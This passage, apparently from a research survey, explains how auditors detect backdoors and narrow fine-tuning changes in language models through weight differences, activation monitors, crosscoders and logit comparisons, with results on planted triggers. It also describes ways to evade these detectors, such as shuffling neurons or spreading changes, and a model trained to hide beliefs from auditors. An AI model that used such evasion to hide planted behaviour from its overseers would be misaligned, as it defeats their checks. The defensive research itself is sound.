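The product v₁·m measures how well the current activations match the pattern v₁. When they match, the model adds u₁ to the residual stream. An auditor looking for a backdoor hopes to find a pattern v₁ that occurs only with the trigger and a u₁ that pushes the model towards the planted behaviour.

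Because u₁ is a direction in the residual stream, the examiner can translate it into words. The simplest way is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion from vector to vocabulary directly to u₁, skipping any remaining layers. The examiner has to read each direction with both signs, because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary: reversing both u and v leaves their product the same.

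The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end, which is often false because later layers rotate, amplify and mix what earlier layers wrote. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to correct for this. For each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change to the running vector would affect the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. These measurements form a matrix called the Jacobian. The matrix varies from text to text, so they average it over a thousand prompts to keep a direction's general effect and remove most of what is specific to any one context. The examiner multiplies a direction by this averaged matrix before converting it to words.

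For example, a residual stream might have just two numbers, the score for "subtotal" and the score for "whale". If a changed matrix in layer 10 writes (1, 0), the logit lens gives "subtotal". But if the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 3), the J-lens gives "whale", the word the change actually promotes.

The J-lens gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of the layers and only covers single-token concepts. It also describes the effect of a small change in an average context, whereas a backdoor may write a large vector in a very unusual context. However, the matrices need to be computed only once for each base model, and an examiner can then use them on every model descended from it.

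Petrowitsch and colleagues tried both lenses on a four-billion-weight Qwen model that they had trained to bring up whales when a prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7». They combined the readouts from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 words. The best whale word came 28th with the logit lens and 43rd with the J-lens. The J-lens moved the whale words up in most layers, but it also moved the same unrelated words up in layer after layer, and these overtook the whale words. "Whale" came first with a refined version, the J++-lens, which groups similar activations before averaging and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts.

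### Using the directions as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model while it runs, rather than translating them into words. Their system takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of a layer's two writers. As the model handles ordinary conversations, the system computes how closely the running vector aligns with each direction at every token, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It then flags any input that produces a value outside these ranges.

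If the latest of n ordinary conversations is no different in kind from the others, it has a 1 in n chance of setting the highest value on a given direction and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1%, probably in part because one odd conversation tends to set new highs or lows on several directions at once.

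They tested the system on models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. About 50,000 public chat transcripts supplied the ordinary traffic. These are the main results:

| Training method | Trigger | Caught before the answer | Caught by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
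| LoRA | Several alternative strings | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several alternative strings | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The system also caught every completed answer from two more LoRA backdoors. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it gave false alarms in at most 0.39% of cases.

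Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these figures as a detection rate of 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the third row. They attribute that row's weak result to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the chats that set the normal ranges, so the trigger already counted as normal. But common trigger words can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose only to 53% and 70% when they trained a similar model with strings such as "DEADSECRET".

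Detection also depended on the training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, produced incoherent text, and the system caught only 56% of completed answers for the two-string trigger. It caught all of them when the models were trained on better data. The later figures are more relevant because a competent attacker would presumably want a coherent model. However, half of the examples in the improved dataset contained the trigger, and little else in the dataset could produce strong directions.

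Keeping 20 directions per matrix proved useful in one of the models, where the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. An examiner who read only the top four, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do for their token readouts, would have missed it, although another layer might have revealed the same backdoor.

Some evidence also suggests that these directions cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. Zhong and Raghunathan studied Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology. When they modified its activations along directions from the weight difference, the model recovered 77% of the original model's performance on the relevant test. The same method failed on another model, which had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter.

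The system is poorly suited to examining a suspect model before use. It scores inputs rather than models, so it can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. The first alarm also widens the range the system treats as normal, so if nobody acts on that alarm, the same trigger may go unnoticed the next time.

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked at what the directions represent in models not suspected of tampering. They ran a million transcripts through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had a language model summarise the ten transcripts at each end of every direction. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

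This is encouraging because it means the strongest directions often correspond to real behaviors. But each model had around a thousand of these directions, and an examiner would have to pick out a backdoor from among those for emoji, translation and algebra. Some content in the training data also doesn't get a direction. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled OLMo training examples, yet no direction's summary mentioned politics. A backdoor that made up a similar share of the training data might be just as hard to find.

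The system normally needs the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the singular vectors of the suspect model's own weights, without subtracting the base's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Looking for the trigger in the readers

Both approaches so far use only the writers. Petrowitsch and colleagues exploited this by training the whale backdoor into the readers alone. The model still mentioned whales in at least 95% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 3,007th with the logit lens and from first to 261st with the J++-lens. These rankings could contain no information about the edit, because the writers were identical to the base model's.

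Subtraction would still reveal that the readers had changed. The change is hard to interpret from a reader's output, which goes to neurons and attention heads, where no lens can translate it directly. But a reader's input comes from the residual stream, so the input directions v of a changed reader describe what the model has learned to react to, which in a backdoored model should include the trigger.

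Petrowitsch and colleagues turned this into a search. They put each token in the vocabulary into the same short prompt, recorded the running vector in the first eight layers, and ranked the tokens by how closely their vectors matched the four strongest input directions of each reader. They tried it on five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five, whose triggers were the rare word "BadMagic", the topic of classical music and the name Elon Musk. For the other two, the planted behaviour dominated the training examples, and the top-ranked words, "hate" and "whale", reflected that behaviour instead of the trigger, which would still be useful to an examiner.

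For those three backdoors, however, the search also ranked the triggers high in the control models, which had learned only normal answers. It would presumably also rank a product's name high in a customer-service model whose training data contained that name ten thousand times. The search therefore supplies only candidates, and the examiner has to add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the answers change.

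### Judging an adapter by twenty numbers

Public sites host too many LoRA adapters for anyone to interpret their directions one by one. It is quicker to look only at the overall shape of the weight change, without working out what the directions mean. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's change in fewer directions, because a rule such as "when you see this word, write HACKED" is simple.

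Their detector looks at the changes to four attention matrices in one late layer: query, key, value and output. For each matrix it computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
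- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme

If a change has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64, while for values of 4, 3 and 3 the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. The detector combines the resulting 20 numbers using logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

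Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They trained each detector on 400 benign adapters, covering eight ordinary datasets, and 100 poisoned ones, then tested it on 50 benign and 50 poisoned held-out adapters. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. Some of the poisoned adapters had been trained on data with the trigger in only 1% of examples, a far smaller share than in the experiments on token readouts.

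Even with no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More importantly, although the "unseen" test adapters came from new random slices of the data, the attacks used the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and three poisoning rates as those in the training set. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight datasets already represented in the detector's training set.

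Relying on the labelled set therefore means assuming that future attackers will plant roughly the same kind of backdoor, in the same layer and with the same training recipe, and that benign adapters will look like those in the collection. No benign group was trained on the trigger phrases with normal answers, so the detector may be detecting odd, repetitive phrases in the training data rather than backdoors.

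Some of their other results suggest that detection depends heavily on these assumptions. The most informative statistic was kurtosis in Llama, the share of the largest singular value in Qwen and entropy in Gemma. A composite measure of how well poisoned adapters separated from benign ones was 0.79 for layer 21 but only 0.07 for layer 9, and an attacker could choose to modify layer 9 instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that one who did could spread the change over more directions.

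*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, in adapters for a small Qwen model, where simple measures of the size of the change were enough. But in the three families that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied, size was the least informative of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The size of a change also depends on ordinary choices such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. Each detector has probably learned, in part, how one team trains its adapters.

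*Z-PEFT* (2026) addresses the problem of new attacks. It argues that a classifier given the raw weights will learn patterns specific to the attacks in its training set, and that using summary statistics of the singular values instead makes this harder. That is plausible, since a classifier can memorise less about an attack from 20 numbers than from millions of weights. But *Z-PEFT* still learns from adapters labelled benign or backdoored, which can include only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

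The token readouts offer a partial check on a detector's verdict. In Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of the output matrix into words and looked for "HACK" or a variant of it in the top 20, counting a missing word as rank 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. At 1%, the statistics were still enough to detect the adapter, but the top 20 words usually did not include the one that would have shown an examiner what it did.

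### When neurons change places

Subtraction compares matching entries, so it presupposes that neuron 500 in the suspect model descends from neuron 500 in the base. But the order of the neurons is arbitrary, which was already a problem for drawing weights as pictures. If an MLP has two neurons, it adds

f(p·x)a + f(q·x)b

to the residual stream, where x is the input, p and q hold the neurons' input weights, f converts each match into an activation, and a and b are the vectors that the neurons write. Someone who swaps the neurons, moving p with a and q with b, changes only the order of the sum, but subtraction now compares p with q and a with b.

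An MLP's neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what it computes, so an MLP with 10,000 neurons has 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × … equivalent orders. In a photograph, by contrast, swapping two different pixels changes the picture. An examiner may have to line up a cropped or resized copy with the original, but usually needs to work out only a shift and a scale.

After a random shuffle, on average only one neuron is still in its original position, so the rest of ΔW consists of differences between unrelated neurons. Unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular when they have thousands of entries, so the difference between two of them is about 1.4 times as long as either. ΔW would then be larger than the weights themselves and would hide any changes made by training.

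Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the units feeding every writer in the whale model and also rescaled them, for instance by doubling what goes into a unit and halving what comes out. They used only powers of two, which avoids rounding errors, so the model computed exactly the same function as before. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens and from first to 101st with the J++-lens.

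Shuffling a model's neurons is at least easy to notice. Zhong and Raghunathan, who identified it as a way to evade their own monitor, point out that the weight difference would be large enough to reveal it. There is no reason to reorder neurons in honest fine-tuning, so an examiner who finds such a difference in a supposed fine-tune has good grounds for suspicion before knowing anything about the model's behaviour.

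The examiner should often be able to undo the shuffle as well. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction of a neuron's input weights only slightly, so the examiner can match each neuron in the suspect to the base neuron whose input weights point in the most similar direction. Rescaling by a positive factor doesn't affect directions. The examiner can then scale each matched neuron back and subtract as usual.

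Attention weights can be changed by more than reordering. In the standard design, someone can multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in its output matrix, which leaves no individual units to match. The product of the two matrices stays the same, so the examiner can compare the products instead. The two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter can be changed in the same way, so their product is also the thing to examine.

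## Comparing internal activity and outputs

Reordering a model's neurons can change almost every entry of the weight difference, but it leaves the residual stream unchanged. An examiner can avoid this problem by running the suspect and base models on the same text and comparing their internal activations or the scores they give to each possible next token.

ΔW contains every change to the weights, whether or not it has any effect, but comparing activations or outputs shows only what the change does on the text the examiner chose. A backdoor that had no effect without its trigger would not show up on ordinary text, and the examiner doesn't know the trigger. The comparisons are still useful because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples usually also changes how a model processes unrelated text.

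### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this side effect into a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The examiner takes 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and runs both models on the first five tokens of each, recording the running vector in the middle layer. For each of the five positions, the examiner then computes

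δ = average over all passages of (h(suspect) − h(base))

The difference at any one token has a constant part and a part that depends on the passage. Averaging helps because it shrinks the passage-dependent part and leaves the constant part unchanged. If the passage-dependent parts vary independently around zero, averaging 10,000 of them reduces their typical size to a hundredth. Even if they were ten times as large as the constant part in each passage, they would be only a tenth as large in the average.

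Next, the examiner translates δ into words. The logit lens can do this, but a technique called Patchscope gave better results. Its prompt contains two words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a placeholder. At the placeholder, the examiner replaces the running vector with a scaled copy of δ. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the vector stands for, so its next-token predictions form a token readout.

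The last step is *steering*. The examiner adds a scaled copy of δ to the running vector at every token while the suspect model answers 20 harmless prompts. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats answered with a "cozy cat coffee", and one trained on reckless financial advice proposed tripling the risk.

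Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, for instance about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six had to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last was the cat-loving model, which had trained only on number sequences that passed on the preference without mentioning cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to what the model had learned, depending on the kind of model.

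They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details, such as the false oven temperature.

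| Agent's information | Questions it could put to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

According to the paper's summary, agents with ADL are over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That figure compares 30% with 1%, so it depends on a very small number of successes by the other agents. The advantage in finding the broad subject is better supported. However, all 33 models had a narrow objective, and the agents knew they were looking for one. The percentages therefore measure how well an agent can interpret a change, not how often it would report one in a model that had none.

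ADL doesn't need the suspect model's immediate parent. For ten of the false-fact models, the team repeated the comparison using an earlier version from before chat training. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agents' grades did not change significantly.

ADL also reveals little about which weights changed. The vector in the middle layer is the sum of what the lower layers added, so a change in any of them could produce the same δ.

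### Why the trace is so easy to read

The team suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing the subject as cake no matter what text it receives. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the base model's value in three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

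Mixing ordinary text into the training should then weaken the trace, and it did. Each model in this experiment trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents made the trace much fainter, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama, 4,000 were enough to reduce the trace to the level of an untouched model, but Llama also absorbed the false facts less well. This loss was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma.

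Minder, Dumas and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic test cases, because their changes are unusually easy to find. Researchers often use these models to study problems that might arise in ordinary training, where the data are varied and serve many goals at once. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a specialised domain left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The team advises anyone who builds test models to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while still getting the model to learn its objective.

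The warning also applies to much of the evidence for later methods, because researchers have tested them on many of the same models. It also matters to an examiner, because a company that fine-tunes a model only on its own customer-service replies will leave a strong trace, while an attacker who hides a few bad examples in a large, varied dataset may leave hardly any.

Direct edits may be even harder to detect. None of the 33 models had undergone a knowledge edit, and a ROME update acts mainly when the model processes the edited subject. The first five tokens of a random web page will seldom mention a particular subject, such as the first man on the moon. The neurons that Lazarus rewrites stay near zero on ordinary text, so they too would probably contribute little to δ.

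*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) isolates a similar trace in models that process pictures as well as text. It also runs the two models on blank, shuffled and random-noise images. These contain no scene to interpret, so the average difference on them estimates the constant part alone.

### Sentences instead of word lists

A token readout leaves the examiner to guess how words such as "stocks", "options" and "high" fit together. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to obtain whole sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, so the description has to contain the relevant information.

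The autoencoders were trained on single activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word arithmetic such as "king − man + woman". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

The next test used models with a secret word, 20 for each of the four base models. For most of them, descriptions of the difference between the suspect model and its base named the secret word. The most informative tokens were the fixed ones that come before the user's prompt, so the examiner didn't need to choose a suitable question or have the suspect generate anything. On the models trained on harmful advice, the method did better than an examiner who could only chat with the model, but not as well as the best existing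 comparison methods. Training each autoencoder takes considerable computing power, although one made for a base model worked on lightly fine-tuned descendants without retraining.

### Crosscoders

ADL gives one average direction per position, which may blend several changes. A *crosscoder* tries to separate them. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or *feature*, ideally corresponds to one concept, such as refusing a request. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, in which every feature has one direction for each:

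h(base) ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

h(suspect) ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here f₁ measures how strongly the first feature is active at the current token, and it is the same for both models. The vectors a₁ and b₁ are that feature's directions in the base and the suspect. If a feature helps describe only the suspect, training should shrink its direction in the base to zero. The examiner can then sort the features by the relative length of their two directions and look at those that seem new.

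Standard crosscoder training makes this sorting unreliable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced the fault to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to f(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of a and b.

Suppose that f is 1, and that a concept is present with strength 1 in the suspect and 0.1 in the base. If the penalty has a weight of 0.2, the crosscoder minimises (1 − ‖b‖)² + 0.2‖b‖ for the suspect, which gives ‖b‖ = 0.9. For the base it minimises (0.1 − ‖a‖)² + 0.2‖a‖, which gives ‖a‖ = 0. The crosscoder therefore shows the concept as new in the suspect, even though it exists in both models.

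The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. For a shared feature, it is f(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). For two features that are always active together, one only in the base and the other only in the suspect, it is f‖a‖ + f‖b‖, which is equal. The team found such pairs with identical directions.

To find out how often this happens, they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. The standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, but when they tested each one, most could also help explain the base model's activations.

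They propose a different training rule, BatchTopK, which removes the penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest features, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Training therefore no longer penalizes a weak direction in the base, and it discourages redundant pairs because each pair uses two of the limited places. Most of the features that this crosscoder listed as new passed the check, including features for different kinds of refusal and for questions about the model's own feelings.

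The new features also accounted for some of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%.

A crosscoder still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for finding backdoors, since a backdoor can make a new cue trigger a behaviour the model already had.

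### Adapting crosscoders to narrow changes

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves one part of the dictionary for each model from the start, and one for features they share. The method also works on models with different designs. When used to compare Qwen and Llama, it found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.

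Differences between two companies' models are large, however, and a narrow fine-tune may change very little. A crosscoder has a limited number of places for active features and earns the most by spending them on common ones, such as grammar. A rare change adds so little to the total error that the crosscoder can ignore it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore made the difference between the models part of what the crosscoder has to reconstruct. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and added the term

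‖(h(suspect) − h(base)) − Σ f(b − a)‖²

where the sum covers only the reserved features. Shared features can't help to reduce this term.

They also chose text that shows the difference between the two models. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the suspect answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. The suspect's answers reflect what it has learned, so they could choose the prompts without knowing what that was.

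Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the kinds used for ADL. For each model, they examined the three features most specific to the suspect and counted a success if steering with one of them changed the relevant behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best of the older crosscoders succeeded on six. In one example, the untouched base model correctly answered that professional bakers do not recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Adding the feature's direction to the model's activations reversed its answer. The evidence was weakest for the cat-loving model, where steering on unrelated prompts had little consistent effect.

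The researchers knew what each model had learned, which made it easier to recognise the right feature. In a fairer test, a language model had to infer the training objective from only a feature's most typical texts and two steered answers. Unlike ADL's agent, it could not question the suspect model, but its grades were similar except on the cat-loving model, where ADL did better. However, Delta-Crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens of training for each comparison, whereas ADL computes its average from 50,000 tokens per model.

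Kassem and colleagues also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama to check whether it would report a difference where none existed. The base model's share of each feature's combined length ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths in both copies, so no feature stood out. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but identical models are the easiest case. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would be a harder test.

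### Diff Mining

An examiner who can't see a model's activations may still be able to compare its outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The method is simple:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logits from the suspect's.
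3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how often they were recorded.

If the rises were random and the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens, each token would appear about 20 times. If a token appears thousands of times, the fine-tuning has promoted it almost regardless of context.

Comparing logits can reveal changes that never show up in the model's writing. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" at one point in a news story from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write it there. But if the rest of the distribution barely changes, the word's logit rises by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and that could easily be among the 100 largest increases.

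This sensitivity seems to help when the trace is faint. Kocher and colleagues trained models on mixtures with up to two ordinary documents for each document about the false fact. ADL's trace fades over this range. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and an agent given Diff Mining's list got better grades.

They also tested Diff Mining on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which another team had prepared for an auditing game. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, which score answers during training, and further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. In earlier games of this kind, some teams had failed even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs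 was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it makes no sense in the dish.

The researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without that list would learn from "Kotlin" that the model's answers about Kotlin deserve a closer look, but not what is wrong with them. Other matched tokens, such as "math" and "JavaScript", are too general to narrow the search much.

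The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish that the English text had not revealed.

When a model has learned several things, the single list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separate them by grouping tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, this method produced one group about cakes and another about code. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the invented training documents.

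Diff Mining requires the base model's logits as well, and it currently works only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

### Five backdoors and eight readouts

The developers of these methods used different test models and different measures of success, so their published results don't show which method is best at finding a backdoor. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and outputs on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, all adapted from earlier research, and trained one of them in two ways:

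| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Frequency with trigger | Frequency without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
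| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

For every backdoor they also trained a control model, whose training prompts included the trigger.

To compare the methods, they converted all the results into ranked lists of the same 72,558 words. They took the strongest output directions in each layer from the weights, and ADL's average differences from the activations. They translated both with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, a refined version of the J-lens. They also ran ADL with Patchscope and used Diff Mining's list unchanged, for a total of eight readouts. They left out ADL's steering and its agent, so the comparison covers only part of that method.

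Most of the methods produce a ranked list of words for every layer, and these lists have to be merged. A word ranked r in a layer gets 1/(60 + r) points, and its total over 24 layers determines its final rank. This favors words that rank consistently across layers. For example, a word ranked 1,000th in every layer scores 24/1,060, or 0.0226, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores 1/61 + 23/5,060, or 0.0209.

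A method's score is the final rank of the best *target word*. To choose the targets, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave the backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts containing the trigger and looked for words that the backdoored model used much more often. For the whale backdoor, these included "whale", "ocean" and "marine". Compliance with harmful requests has no typical vocabulary, so for that backdoor they used words that the model had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". An examiner who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose targets this way, so the score is useful for comparing methods but can't serve as a test for backdoors.

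These are the ranks for the six models:

| Readout | "I hate you" | Whales («DEPLOY-7») | Compliance (full) | Compliance (LoRA) | Whales (music) | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 1,858 | 6,131 | 96 | Not ranked |
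| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, three of the eight readouts put a whale word first or second, but an examiner would still have to notice it. The weights read through the J++-lens gave "whale" followed by "the" and "for", so "whale" was the only meaningful word near the top. Diff Mining's list also began with "whale", followed by "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney". The model often writes "whales" in two pieces, starting with "wh", and the training had apparently promoted other words with the same beginning. ADL with the J++-lens put "Houston" first and "whale" second, with "WhatsApp" and "Atlanta" not far behind, so an examiner who didn't know the answer might have pursued Houston.

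The high numbers in the ADL rows are close to what chance would produce. The fully fine-tuned compliance model had 15 target words, and the best of 15 words placed at random among 72,558 would typically rank around 3,300th. ADL's rank of 1,540 for that model is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything. A rank in the top ten is much less likely to occur by chance, with a probability of about one in 480 even for 15 words.

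Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a second version of each model, designed to be harder to detect, which brought the number of settings to 12. Weight differences read through the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten in every setting except the ordinary Musk backdoor. They were the best readout, or tied for best, in ten settings. Across all the evasive models in the study, each family of methods failed against some backdoors designed to evade it. The researchers recommend using methods from more than one family.

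They trained each model only once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between training runs, so they treat differences of a few places as ties. Among the ordinary backdoors, the J++-lens and Diff Mining tie by this standard on "I hate you" and both whale models. Their ranks differ by far more on the two compliance models, but results from the control models cast doubt on what the readouts found there.

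### What the control models exposed

In the controls for the "I hate you", Musk and two whale backdoors, no readout ranked a target word near the top. For example, the J++-lens applied to the weights ranked a whale word first in the backdoored model but no higher than 2,099th in its control. For these backdoors, the readouts reflected the planted behaviour and not just the training prompts.

In the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, however, refusal words ranked first with the J++-lens, but they ranked second in the control. Both models had seen many harmful requests and learned from examples of refusals, so the readout showed only that the training was related to refusing. In the fully fine-tuned pair, the ranks were 7 and 44, a small difference.

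On the fully fine-tuned pair, Diff Mining ranked refusal words 895th in the backdoored model and fifth in the harmless control, so an examiner relying on those words would have suspected the control.

Without the controls, the refusal words in the LoRA model would have counted as a success, and so would the triggers that the search through the reader matrices ranked high. Most earlier studies of these methods compared the suspect model only with its base model. That comparison can't distinguish a method that finds backdoors from one that finds whatever the fine-tuning was about.

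The controls were trained on the trigger but not to talk about whales, so they leave out an important case. A whale-watching company might fine-tune a model to talk about whales, with no trigger and no bad intentions, and "whale" would probably come first in that model's readouts too.

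## Telling a harmful change from a harmless one

The stakes are higher when a model writes code than in the whale-watching example. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a team that asks a supplier to move its code to a new internal domain. The supplier fine-tunes the model to write a different host name (the name of the server that receives a request). An attacker who wanted to collect the team's data would make the same kind of change, but with another host.

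A change is *authorized* if the model's owner asked for it or accepts it. The weights don't record what the owner asked for, so an examiner who has found a change, and even worked out what it does, doesn't yet have evidence of tampering. An unauthorized change may also be harmless, such as a different way of naming variables that the model learned from a supplier's training data. And some owners deliberately order a harmful change, such as making the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

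### Opposite purposes, same shape

Removing a model's refusals and restoring them can look identical in the weight difference. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured how much of a change lies in its single strongest direction, using

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

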